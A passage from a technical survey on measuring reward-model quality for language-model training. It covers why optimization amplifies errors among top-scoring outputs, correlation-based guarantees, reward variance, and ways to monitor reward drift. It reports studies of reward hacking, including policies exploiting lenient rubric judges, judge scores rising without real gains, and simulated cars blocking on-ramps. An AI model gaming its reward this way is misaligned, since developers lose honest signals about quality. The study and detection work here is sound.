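| 0.1 | 1.3 | best-of-9 | 63% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | best-of-100 | over 99.9% | almost none |

Only 1% of response pairs lie entirely within the top 10% of scores, so pairwise accuracy gives only 1% of its weight to how those top responses are ordered among themselves. At λ = 0.1, they make up 63% of the new policy's output. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual reward models for robots, describes a similar case in which errors went unnoticed on the outputs that optimization amplifies.

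These shares describe the policy that training would reach if it ran to the end, and developers usually stop earlier. They also depend on the scale of the scores. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a λ of 0.5 is enough for 76% of outputs to come from the old top 10%.

### The theorem behind "chasing the tail"

Zhang and colleagues give the argument a mathematical form. They assume that true outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that the score is a fixed function f of the true outcome, and that the scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1. A reward model in this setting can put responses in the wrong order but can't change the overall distribution of scores. They prove that the KL divergence then depends only on λ, whatever f is, and that the optimized policy's average true outcome is

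∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/λ) du / [λ(e^(1/λ) − 1)].

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true outcome of a response that scores u. The proof substitutes the reweighted policy into the definitions of the average outcome and the KL divergence. Because the scores have the same distribution for every f, two reward models can differ only in which outcomes receive each score. An error at score u lowers the average outcome by an amount proportional to e^(u/λ), so errors at high scores lower it the most.

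To illustrate this, Zhang and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence for reward models that reverse the order of the best c% of responses or the worst c%. Their formula gives these average outcomes when c is 50:

| λ | No errors | Best half reversed | Worst half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

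Both faulty reward models order 75% of pairs correctly, and they are almost equally good under weak optimization. Under strong optimization, the one that reverses the order of the best half returns the policy to its starting value of 0.50, while the other does no noticeable harm.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a reward model that orders the best 40% correctly does almost as well as a perfect one, however badly it orders the rest. At λ = 0.1, such a model yields 0.89 even if it reverses everything below the best 40%, compared with 0.90 for a perfect one. A model that orders only the best 10% correctly and reverses the rest yields 0.64.

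### When the score is not a function of the outcome

Real reward models give equally good responses different scores whenever they favour length or a particular style. The formula still holds with the response curve Q(u), the average outcome at each score quantile, in place of f⁻¹(u). This is because training changes probabilities according to the score alone, so the mix of good and bad responses at each score stays the same.

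Ranking high-quality outputs accurately is not sufficient for a reward model to guide training well, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues conclude from the theorem. The weight in their formula depends on the score, and a bad response can have a high score. Suppose a reward model orders the best 99% of responses perfectly but gives the worst 1% the highest scores of all. The average outcome then drops from 0.90 to 0.81 at λ = 0.1, and from 0.99 to 0.37 at λ = 0.01.

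Ranking good outputs accurately is therefore sufficient only if no bad output scores above them.

### Rubrics that separate great answers from excellent ones

Zhang and colleagues tested their argument by training Qwen3-8B-Base separately on different sets of rubrics, each made up of yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and refined them using pairs of sample answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (a "good" pair), Gemini 2.5 Pro (a "great" pair), or a pool of 16 leading models (the "diverse" pairs). During training, GPT-4.1-mini checked the policy's responses against the criteria. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policy's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model.

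| Rubrics refined with | Accuracy on stronger model's pairs | Accuracy on weaker model's pairs | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| 1 good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| 1 great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| 4 great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
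| 4 great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair is the most informative. The great pair had higher accuracy than the good pair only on the stronger model's responses, but it led to better policies in all three areas, as the argument predicts. But each accuracy was measured on 1,000 prompts, so a gap of 3.6 points could be due to chance.

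The last two rows fit less well. Adding diversity lowered accuracy on the stronger model's pairs from 49.2% to 47.9%, yet the win rate rose in all three areas. Correlations with the win rates in these areas, calculated from the published figures, are 0.92 to 0.97 for accuracy on the stronger model's pairs and 0.79 to 0.87 for accuracy on the weaker model's pairs. With only five sets of rubrics, this difference is too small to show which accuracy better predicts the win rate.

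The table also groups pairs by which model wrote the responses, so its accuracies don't measure accuracy at the top of the score range. The "high-reward" pairs come from Qwen3-8B, the stronger model, and the "low-reward" pairs come from Qwen3-8B-Base. A bad response from Qwen3-8B counts as high-reward even if its score is low.

Because ties count as errors here, higher accuracy may only mean fewer ties. If 40% of the stronger model's pairs tied under the initial rubrics, the rubrics ordered 67% of the untied pairs correctly. The improvement to 49.2% could then come entirely from ties falling to 27%, with no change in accuracy on untied pairs. Ties are common with rubrics because different combinations of criteria can add up to the same reward, as *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out.

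One of the medical prompts shows how refinement breaks a tie. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro both correctly diagnosed a blood clot behind the eye, and the initial rubric gave each 18 points out of 20. The refined rubric added criteria for urgent imaging and for naming other nerves the clot might affect. Only one answer met them, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. Breaking ties is useful for training, but it differs from correcting a wrong order.

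GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the win rates might partly reflect its own preferences. But scores also rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones on HealthBench, an outside benchmark that grades medical answers against rubrics curated by experts. In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with one pair peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on rubrics refined with diverse pairs did not decline until late in the run.

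### The case for correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, defend a statistic computed over the whole range. They define a reasonable proxy as a score that correlates with the true outcome on the outputs of the starting policy. They then prove a guarantee for any new policy that only produces outputs the starting policy could also produce:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [score gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

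Both gains are measured in standard deviations on the starting policy's outputs, and r is the Pearson correlation on those outputs. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, minus 1. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so χ² penalizes large increases in an output's probability much more heavily. An output that has become 1,000 times as likely adds 999 times its new probability to χ², but only 6.9 times that probability to the KL divergence.

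The proof is short:

1. Let s and t be the standardized score and true outcome, and let e = s − rt. On the starting policy's outputs, e has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
2. Changing the policy changes the average of e by the sum, over all responses, of e × (new probability − old probability).
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large a sum of products can be, this change is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ².
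4. The new average of e equals the score gain minus r times the true gain. That difference is therefore at most √((1 − r²) χ²), and rearranging gives the guarantee.

For best-of-N, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives χ² = (N − 1)²/(2N − 1) from the density of the winner's score quantile. With r = 0.7 and normally distributed scores, the guarantee works out as follows:

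| N | χ² | Score gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if scores and outcomes are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | +0.22 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.03 | +0.31 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 3.27 | 1.42 | +0.19 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 7.26 | 1.77 | −0.23 | 1.24 |
| 64 | 31.3 | 2.34 | −2.36 | 1.64 |

The guarantee is largest at N = 4 and disappears at N = 12. A negative value means that a correlation of 0.7 no longer rules out a decline, but it doesn't predict one, as the last column shows. A positive guarantee at N = 64 requires a correlation above 0.91, which few reward models reach. The requirement is this high because √χ² grows roughly as √(N/2), while the highest of N normal scores rises much more slowly. The reward model can make large errors on a small fraction of the starting policy's outputs without lowering r very much, and best-of-64 can select those outputs.

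The guarantee can be too conservative even for weak optimization. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both the score and the true outcome, yet the guarantee is not positive for any policy.

Its main practical use is to set the strength of a penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend subtracting √χ² × √(1 − r²) × the standard deviation of the scores, so a better-correlated reward model needs a weaker penalty. In their RLHF experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true outcome. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the KL version reached 16.81 and the χ² version 16.94. These two results are too close to show which penalty is better, but both are far higher than the result without a penalty.

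### Weak optimization uses the middle of the range

Correlation and accuracy at the top are less opposed than they seem. As λ decreases from a very large value, the optimal policy moves gradually away from the starting policy. Its average true outcome rises, per unit of 1/λ, at a rate equal to the within-prompt covariance between score and true outcome, measured on the outputs of the policy at that point. This covariance has the same sign as the corresponding correlation, so the correlation on the starting policy's outputs is the right statistic for telling whether optimization will help at the very start.

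Later in optimization, the correlation has to be measured on the current policy's outputs. In the example where the best half is reversed, it starts at 0.75 and falls to zero near λ = 0.22, where the average outcome peaks. By then, most of the policy's outputs come from the upper part of the original score range, so relabelling them covers much the same responses as looking closely at the top of the old outputs.

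Accuracy at the top can be a poor guide when optimization is weak. The reward model that orders the best 10% correctly and reverses the rest has perfect accuracy at the top. But optimizing for it at λ = 1 lowers the average outcome from 0.50 to 0.47, because 85% of the new policy's outputs still come from the part of the range it reverses.

This objection implies that the slice should be wider when optimization is weaker. For best-of-N, a suitable width is roughly the top 1/N. For KL-penalized training with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, it is the top λ. When λ is small, the top λ contains about 63% of the optimized policy's outputs, and the top 3λ contains about 95%.

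### Training also needs a spread of scores

A reward model can be accurate across the whole score range and still improve a policy slowly. Razin and colleagues trace this to low *reward variance*, the variance of the scores among a policy's responses to the same prompt. Policy gradient algorithms, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, compare the scores of sampled responses, so nearly equal scores provide little training signal. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten.

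In their main experiment, they used scores from ArmoRM, an open reward model, as the true outcomes for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order, so its accuracy was perfect but its variance was only 0.11. The other five had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and correctly ordered 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses.

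The true outcome improved more slowly under the perfectly accurate reward model than under less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on ArmoRM itself, whose variance was 0.26. But with more training, the true outcome levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could decline.

After one epoch, the gain in true outcome had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with the average of variance and overall accuracy. The negative correlation is due in large part to the inclusion of a reward model built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship between accuracy and results depends on which reward models are compared.

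Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. In reinforcement learning, multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't easily fix the problem, because it also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient. In preliminary experiments, it did not change the pattern of results.

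Reward variance affects how fast a policy moves, but the policy can move in the wrong direction. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest increases in its own score. Because it was inaccurate, the true outcome did not rise to match. A developer who uses reinforcement learning should therefore track accuracy along with reward variance, which is easy to measure because it needs no labels.

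Low variance may also be a problem, especially among the best responses. As a policy improves, more of its responses satisfy every criterion in a rubric and tie for the highest score. A rubric that can't separate great responses from excellent ones then gives the policy almost nothing to learn from, even if it never puts two responses in the wrong order.

### Outputs that today's top slice does not contain

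Labels on the current top-scoring outputs give little information about responses that the policy has not yet learned to produce. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a few self-driving cars regulated motorway traffic. The score was average speed and the true outcome was commuting time. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved quickly, but the cars behind them never got on. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so a developer could have examined the fastest 1% of ordinary traffic without finding the fault.

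Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how such faults grow in language models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini deciding which rubric criteria each response met. Three stronger models from different companies checked its decisions. On the starting policy's medical responses, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10% of criteria. Among the criteria GPT-4o-mini had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

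The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising. With a stronger checker, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by type of error, such as accepting an answer that meets only half of a two-part criterion. The mixture of types barely changed during training, even as the number of errors grew. By labelling high-scoring responses at the start, a developer could have found the kinds of mistake that the policy would later exploit, but would have needed new labels as the policy changed to estimate how common they had become.

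Excellent responses from another model are a poor substitute for the policy's own future outputs. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on pairs of medical answers, then trained a policy with each one. The win rate was 26.8% when the policy itself had written the pairs and 22.4% when Gemini 2.5 Pro had written them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features of Gemini's answers.

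The labels can also share the reward model's blind spots. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, strong judges who followed the rubrics preferred the trained policy, while those without rubrics preferred the starting one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal in medicine. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the grading, training raised the share of rubric points by 5.5 percentage points but lowered the score on physicians' criteria by 28.1. When the judge came from the same model family as the training reward, the gain was 17.7 points and the loss only 8.2. Labels for the top-scoring slice should therefore come from people or a model unrelated to the reward model.

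### Why rank accuracy often does as well

So far, measures that focus on the top of the score range haven't clearly predicted the results of optimization better than whole-range measures, though they should if optimization exploits the top. Wen and colleagues found almost no difference between the two kinds of measure. In the audit by Gui and colleagues, rank accuracy identified the cases that needed a cap on N about as well as tail excess did.

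One likely reason is that most faulty reward models make errors across the whole range of scores. A model that has learned little about programming ranks both ordinary and top-scoring programs badly, so either measure reveals the problem. Reward models with errors only at the top are easy to construct but seem to be rare in practice.

Sampling error is another reason not to assume that a developer should watch the top scores first. Of 300 randomly chosen labelled responses, only about 30 are in the top 10% of scores. If each outcome is either right or wrong, the standard error of the average can be as large as 9 percentage points for those 30, compared with 3 points for all 300. A statistic for the top 10% can therefore be a worse guide from month to month, even if it covers exactly the right responses. The fact that optimization shifts weight toward high scores justifies watching the top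 first only if there are enough labels there, or if faults there are serious enough to outweigh the extra noise.

Gui and colleagues more modestly present tail excess as a complement to rank accuracy, with the advantage that it shows which values of N are at risk.

### The version of the argument that survives

When optimization is strong enough that most outputs come from a narrow band of high scores, the average true outcome in that band largely determines the result. Statistics computed over the whole range of scores can't alone establish that outcomes in the band are good. If scores are normally distributed, even a correlation of 0.7 doesn't guarantee any improvement from best-of-n sampling when n is 12 or more.

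The band must consist of the highest-scoring responses, including any bad ones, and its width should match the strength of the optimization. For best-of-2 or a very short training run, the band is so wide that correlation and pairwise accuracy work just as well. For reinforcement learning, the outcomes in the band predict the result only while the policy still produces similar responses, so the labels become outdated as training continues.

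Under these conditions, a low or falling average outcome at the top is a reason to stop or reduce optimization, even if pairwise accuracy is steady. A good average is weaker evidence for continuing, because it covers only the optimization strength and the kinds of responses the developer has tested.

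## Tracking the statistics over time

A policy in training keeps producing new kinds of responses, so labels on its past top-scoring outputs become less representative of its current ones. Monitoring therefore requires new labels every period and a way to tell whether a change in the statistic comes from the reward model, the labels, the policy or chance.

### A frozen set and a fresh set

The *frozen set* is a fixed collection of prompts and responses, such as eight responses to each of 300 prompts. Every period, the current reward model rescores all of it and annotators relabel part of it. The policy can't alter these responses, so any real change on this set comes from the reward model or the labels. Two comparisons separate those causes:

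- If the new scores agree less well with the original labels, the reward model has changed.
- If the original scores agree less well with the new labels, the labelling has changed.

Annotators should see the frozen responses mixed in with new ones, without knowing which are which. The team must also keep the frozen set out of the reward model's training data, or every retraining will appear to improve the model. If the reward model hasn't changed, rescoring the set should reproduce the old scores, and any difference probably comes from the software around the model.

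The *fresh set* consists of the current policy's responses to a sample of current prompts, with scores and labels produced in the same way. If a statistic changes on the fresh set but not on the frozen one, the cause is the policy or the prompts. The frozen set can't replace the fresh one, because a reward model may still score older responses accurately while failing on current ones. Each fresh set can be archived and used later as a newer frozen set.

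### Reweighting the fresh set

A statistic can fall on the fresh set although every score still predicts the same outcome, for instance because the prompts have become harder. To check for this, sort the old and new data into cells by type of prompt and range of scores, and give each new item the weight

share of old data in its cell / share of new data in its cell.

Suppose 80% of last period's pairs were chat and 20% were mathematics, with pairwise accuracies of 0.78 and 0.63, for an overall accuracy of 0.75. This period only 40% are chat and the rest are mathematics, and the overall accuracy is 0.69. Weighting each chat pair by 2 and each mathematics pair by 1/3 restores last period's mix. The weighted accuracy is 0.75, so only the mix has changed. If it had stayed at 0.69, the relation between score and outcome would have changed.

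Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), so 1,000 of these new pairs give the same precision as 600 equally weighted pairs. The loss can be much worse when the spread of scores has narrowed. If scores are normally distributed and their standard deviation has fallen to 71% of its old value or less, the weights have infinite variance, and the estimate depends mostly on a few responses with extreme scores.

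*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) avoids this by reweighting both periods to a shared population of the kinds of example common in both. If p and q are the old and new densities, the shared density is proportional to pq/(p + q). The weights come from a classifier trained to tell old examples from new ones. Each old example gets the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new example gets the probability that it is old, so no weight exceeds 1 before rescaling.

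Their method splits a change in average performance into three parts. Here is an invented example with the average true outcome in three score bands:

| Score band | Share, old | Share, new | Outcome, old | Outcome, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| High | 40% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Very high | 0% | 30% | none seen | 0.40 |

The average outcome fell from 0.62 to 0.57. The shared population is 40% low-scoring and 60% high-scoring responses, with an average outcome of 0.68 under the old relation and 0.62 under the new one. The move towards higher-scoring responses therefore raised the average by 0.06, the weaker relation among high scores lowered it by 0.06, and the very high scores that the old policy never reached lowered it by another 0.05. Reweighting old data could not have predicted this last drop, because the old data had no labels for such responses.

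Cai and colleagues apply the same split to any chosen feature of the data. For a reward model, the natural features to choose are prompt type and score. Two responses with the same score may differ in other ways. For example, if the policy has learned to add emojis and responses that score 2 are now worse, the reweighted statistic will correctly show that the relation between score and outcome has changed.

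### How many labels it takes

If a share p of n independent outputs is correct, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). Of 1,000 randomly chosen labelled responses, only about 10 are in the top 1% of scores. An accuracy of 0.70 on those 10 has a standard error of 0.14, so it is nearly useless. With 400 labelled responses in the top 1%, the standard error is 0.023.

Comparing two periods takes more. To detect a change from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power, using an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, each period needs about

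n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

| Fall in pairwise accuracy | Independent pairs per period |
|---|---|
| 0.75 to 0.65 | 330 |
| 0.75 to 0.70 | 1,250 |
| 0.75 to 0.72 | 3,400 |
| 0.75 to 0.73 | 7,500 |

A team that labels 300 pairs per period would notice a fall from 0.75 to 0.70 only 28% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this kind of calculation and a simulation for items that aren't independent across the two models.

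Pairs from the same prompt aren't independent, because one odd prompt or one misjudged response affects many of them. Eight responses to a prompt form 28 pairs. If the correlation between the results of those pairs is 0.1, they give as much information as 28/(1 + 27 × 0.1), or about 7.6, independent pairs. Getting the equivalent of the 1,250 independent pairs then takes about 165 prompts.

Resampling whole prompts gives an honest standard error for any of the statistics:

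1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample.
2. Keep all the responses to each prompt drawn, and compute the statistic.
3. Repeat a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason, and cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, a supposed 95% interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

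Using the same prompts in every period reduces the number of labels needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends computing the difference for each question before averaging, so that differences in difficulty cancel. If results on the same prompts have a correlation of 0.5 between two periods, pairing them halves the number of prompts needed. The team has to keep those prompts out of the policy's training and add some new ones to reflect what users now ask.

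### Placing labels at the top

Scoring a response takes less work than labelling it, so a team can score many responses and choose which to label. Suppose it scores 100,000 responses, then labels 400 drawn at random from the 1,000 highest-scoring and 600 drawn at random from the other 99,000. Weighting each labelled response by the number it represents, 2.5 in the top group and 165 in the rest, gives unbiased averages for the whole pool. If 70% of responses are correct in both groups, the standard error for the top 1% is 0.023, compared with 0.14 if all 1,000 labels were drawn at random from the whole pool. The standard error for the whole pool rises from 0.014 to 0.018.

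For best-of-N, it is better to choose which responses to label within each prompt. With N = 64, the team can label the highest-scoring response to each prompt and three of the other 63 at random. The labels on the winners directly estimate the value of best-of-64. The estimated average outcome for a prompt is (winner + 21 × sum of the other three)/64, and subtracting it from the winner's outcome estimates the gain over a random choice. The random labels can also reveal excellent responses that the reward model scored low.

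### False alarms from repeated looks

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. A team that runs the test monthly has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and with weekly tests the chance is 93%. Tracking five statistics raises the chance further, but by less than if they were independent, because they tend to move together.

A simple way to reduce false alarms in a monthly check is to draw a second, independent sample after an alarm and act only if that sample also raises one. Both samples raise an alarm by chance one time in 400. Requiring both also lowers the chance of catching a real change, to 64% if each sample alone has an 80% chance. When several statistics are tested, *evalci* applies Holm's correction. With five tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on until one fails.

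Continuous monitoring needs a test that stays valid however often anyone checks it. In Li's experiments, 16 of 60 detections by an ordinary rolling test came before the change had happened. Li instead uses *e-processes*, which work like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. To watch for pairwise accuracy below 0.75, a team starts a running product at 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 for each wrongly ordered pair and by 0.933 for each correctly ordered one. If the accuracy is still 0.75, the product stays the same on average, since 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.75 × 0.933 = 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. If the accuracy has fallen to 0.70, the product takes just under 500 pairs on average to reach 20. This method assumes the old accuracy is known exactly, so a team that has only an estimate should test against a somewhat lower figure.

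### Four periods of invented figures

The figures below are invented and leave out sampling error. Annotators grade responses from 0 to 10, and the standard deviation of the grades within a prompt starts at 2. All statistics compare responses to the same prompt. The frozen set is a copy of the first fresh set.

| Period | Set | Pearson r | Spearman's ρ | Pairwise accuracy | Calibration error | Tail excess, top 5% |
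|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| 2 | Frozen | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 2.5 |
| 2 | Fresh | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Frozen | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Fresh | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| 3 | Fresh, reweighted | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| 4 | Frozen | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| 4 | Fresh | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 1.3 |
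| 4 | Fresh, reweighted | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 1.6 |

In period 2, only the calibration error changes, and it changes on both sets. A change in the policy can't affect the frozen set, and new labels would have changed the other statistics too, so the scale of the scores has changed. The team finds that a software update doubled every score, and halves the scores to correct this. The doubling didn't affect best-of-N, but any training done before the fix effectively used half the KL penalty.

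In period 3, the statistics on the frozen set are back to normal, but both correlations, the accuracy and the tail excess have fallen on the fresh set. Reweighting the fresh set to the old spread of scores restores all four. They fell because of range restriction. The policy's scores now have 80% of their former spread, perhaps because the weakened penalty let the policy move further. The reward model doesn't need repair, but best-of-N will gain less because the responses are so similar.

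The dangerous change comes in period 4, when about 1% of the policy's responses get very high scores but poor grades. They make up a fifth of the top 5%, so tail excess drops from 2.0 to 1.3, and reweighting restores only part of the original 2.5. Results on the frozen set haven't changed, which rules out a change in the reward model or the annotators. The policy has started producing responses that the reward model overrates. The team should read the top-scoring responses, stop or weaken the optimization, and retrain the reward model with those responses in the data.

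Pairwise accuracy fell only from 0.67 to 0.66, and detecting that change with 80% power takes about 35,000 independent pairs per period. Detecting the fall in tail excess takes about 120 labels per period in the top 5%. Sampling error is a disadvantage of tracking the top 5% only when labels are spread at random, and a fault this narrow is hard to detect any other way.

### Reward quality measured during training

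Few teams have published such measurements from real training runs, but *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tracks the gap between reward and accuracy. It also compares the reward with a second one, built from the same 27-billion-parameter language model but computed from its answer probabilities in the usual way. On the policy's own samples, the first reward had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the second. When only one of eight answers to a problem was correct, the first reward ranked it highest 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the second.

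The policy trained with the better reward solved 76.8% of the test problems, compared with 75.5% for the other policy. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 3.1 points, so the true difference may be zero. One reason for the small difference is that in 57% of the groups of eight, the answers were all right or all wrong, so better ranking could help only in the 43% that were mixed. A monitor should record the share of mixed groups next to the accuracy, since it limits how much a better reward model can help.

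The calibration also depended on the mix of problems. On the full training set, the reward was slightly too low on average. In a separate run on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the reward averaged 0.28, but true accuracy was 0.17. The researchers had fitted the two calibration parameters on answers of mixed difficulty, and those parameters did not fit the harder set. A single average over all problems would not reveal this kind of error until the mix shifted. The evidence comes from one small policy, on mathematics problems only, with one run per reward.

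Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, tracked a simpler quantity for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A judge model decided whether each attempt had completed its task, and the policy trained on that verdict. A rule-based program checked the same attempts. These are the changes over 75 training steps for one base model, averaged over three groups of tasks:

| Source of the reward | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise in the rule-based pass rate | Rise not confirmed | Success on test tasks |
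|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 25.6% |

CUAJudge is the clearest case of a score rising without a matching rise in true outcomes. Its pass rate was 7.4 points below that of the rules at the start and 17.7 points above it at the end. The two rates were equal at some point in between, so a team that checked only then would have found no average difference. The trend in the gap is therefore more informative than its size. This measure is limited, though, because a reward can be hard to exploit and still give the policy little to learn from. OS-Themis had the smallest rise unconfirmed by the rules of the three judges, yet its policy did hardly better than CUAJudge's on the test tasks.

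The rules also made mistakes. In a separate collection of about 1,000 attempts, another judge disagreed with the rules on 71. A person re-examined those 71 without knowing which verdicts came from the judge, and agreed with the judge on 48. Some of the unconfirmed rise may therefore be real improvement that the rules missed.

Even a reward model that nobody changes goes stale as the policy moves away from the responses in its training data. To remedy this, Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old comparisons towards the current policy and retrain the reward model, with no new labels. Each pair gets the weight

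[new probability of A × new probability of B] / [old probability of A × old probability of B].

On a summarization task with a stronger reward model as the judge, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with standard training to 71.4% after one such retraining and 73.6% after two. But the reweighting may explain little of the gain. To reduce variance, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns even a ratio of a million into 1.014. They also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, and in a single-run comparison that change alone accounted for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. Reweighting can adapt old labels to a new policy only to a limited extent, so a monitor can't count on it to replace fresh labels.

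### Which number to put first

Liu and colleagues recommend evaluating a reward model in the way it will be used. That rule settles most of the choice:

| Use | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Average true outcome of the winners at the N in use, minus the average of all responses | Pairwise accuracy within prompts |
| KL-penalized training | Tail excess on the current policy's responses | Correlation within prompts, on the same responses |
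| Accepting outputs above a threshold | Stated minus observed success rate among outputs just above the threshold | Share of outputs accepted |
| Selecting across prompts | Average true outcome of the kept responses, minus the average of the pool | The same difference for each type of prompt |

For best-of-N, the first statistic to track is the true outcome of the winning responses, which directly measures what the developer wants. The second is pairwise accuracy, because it has less sampling error and shows a general decline in the reward model sooner. A team that plans to raise N should label winners at the larger N before doing so.

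In KL-penalized training, the right slice depends on how far the policy still has to move. Early in a strongly optimized run, the policy still has far to move, so a narrow slice matters. Near the end, the correlation within prompts is a better guide to the next small step. The team should also plot the rise in average score against the rise in average outcome, as Wan and colleagues did, and check the scale of the scores.

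The overall calibration error is too broad for judging a threshold. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports that answers to general-knowledge questions with an uncalibrated score above 0.9 were right 94% of the time, but programs with such scores were right only 74% of the time. A team that accepts everything above 0.9 would want to track accuracy above that threshold separately for each kind of task. Reducing the calibration error can take few labels, as 100 labelled programs brought it from 0.142 to 0.090 for code.

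Selection across prompts is the one use in which a pooled statistic should lead, since responses to different prompts compete with each other.

### Late outcomes and noisy labels

Some true outcomes take weeks to arrive, such as whether a customer came back or a program kept working. The team should file each outcome under the period when the policy wrote the response, and compare periods after the same amount of time has passed for each. Failures often become known before successes, so a month with half its outcomes missing can look worse than a complete month just because those outcomes are missing.

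Where labels are missing, Liu and colleagues suggest watching signals that don't need them: the distribution of scores, the share of outputs rejected, disagreement among checkers, and responses with a very high reward but weak support elsewhere. These signals help identify what to label first, but they don't show that outcomes have got worse.

A stronger judge model can also make estimates from a small number of human labels more precise. The estimate is the judge's average score over all responses, plus the average of the human score minus the judge's score on the responses that people labelled. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 responses, and on a random 300 of them the human pass rate is 6 points lower than the judge's. The estimate is then 74%. If the human and judge labels agree on 90% of the 300, the standard error is 0.018, which would take about 570 human labels to match without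 the judge. The correction removes the judge's average error over the whole sample, but not within the top slice, which needs its own human labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses this idea to monitor a model continuously and raise an alarm. In its question-answering test, the false alarm rate stayed below the 15% target at every time step.

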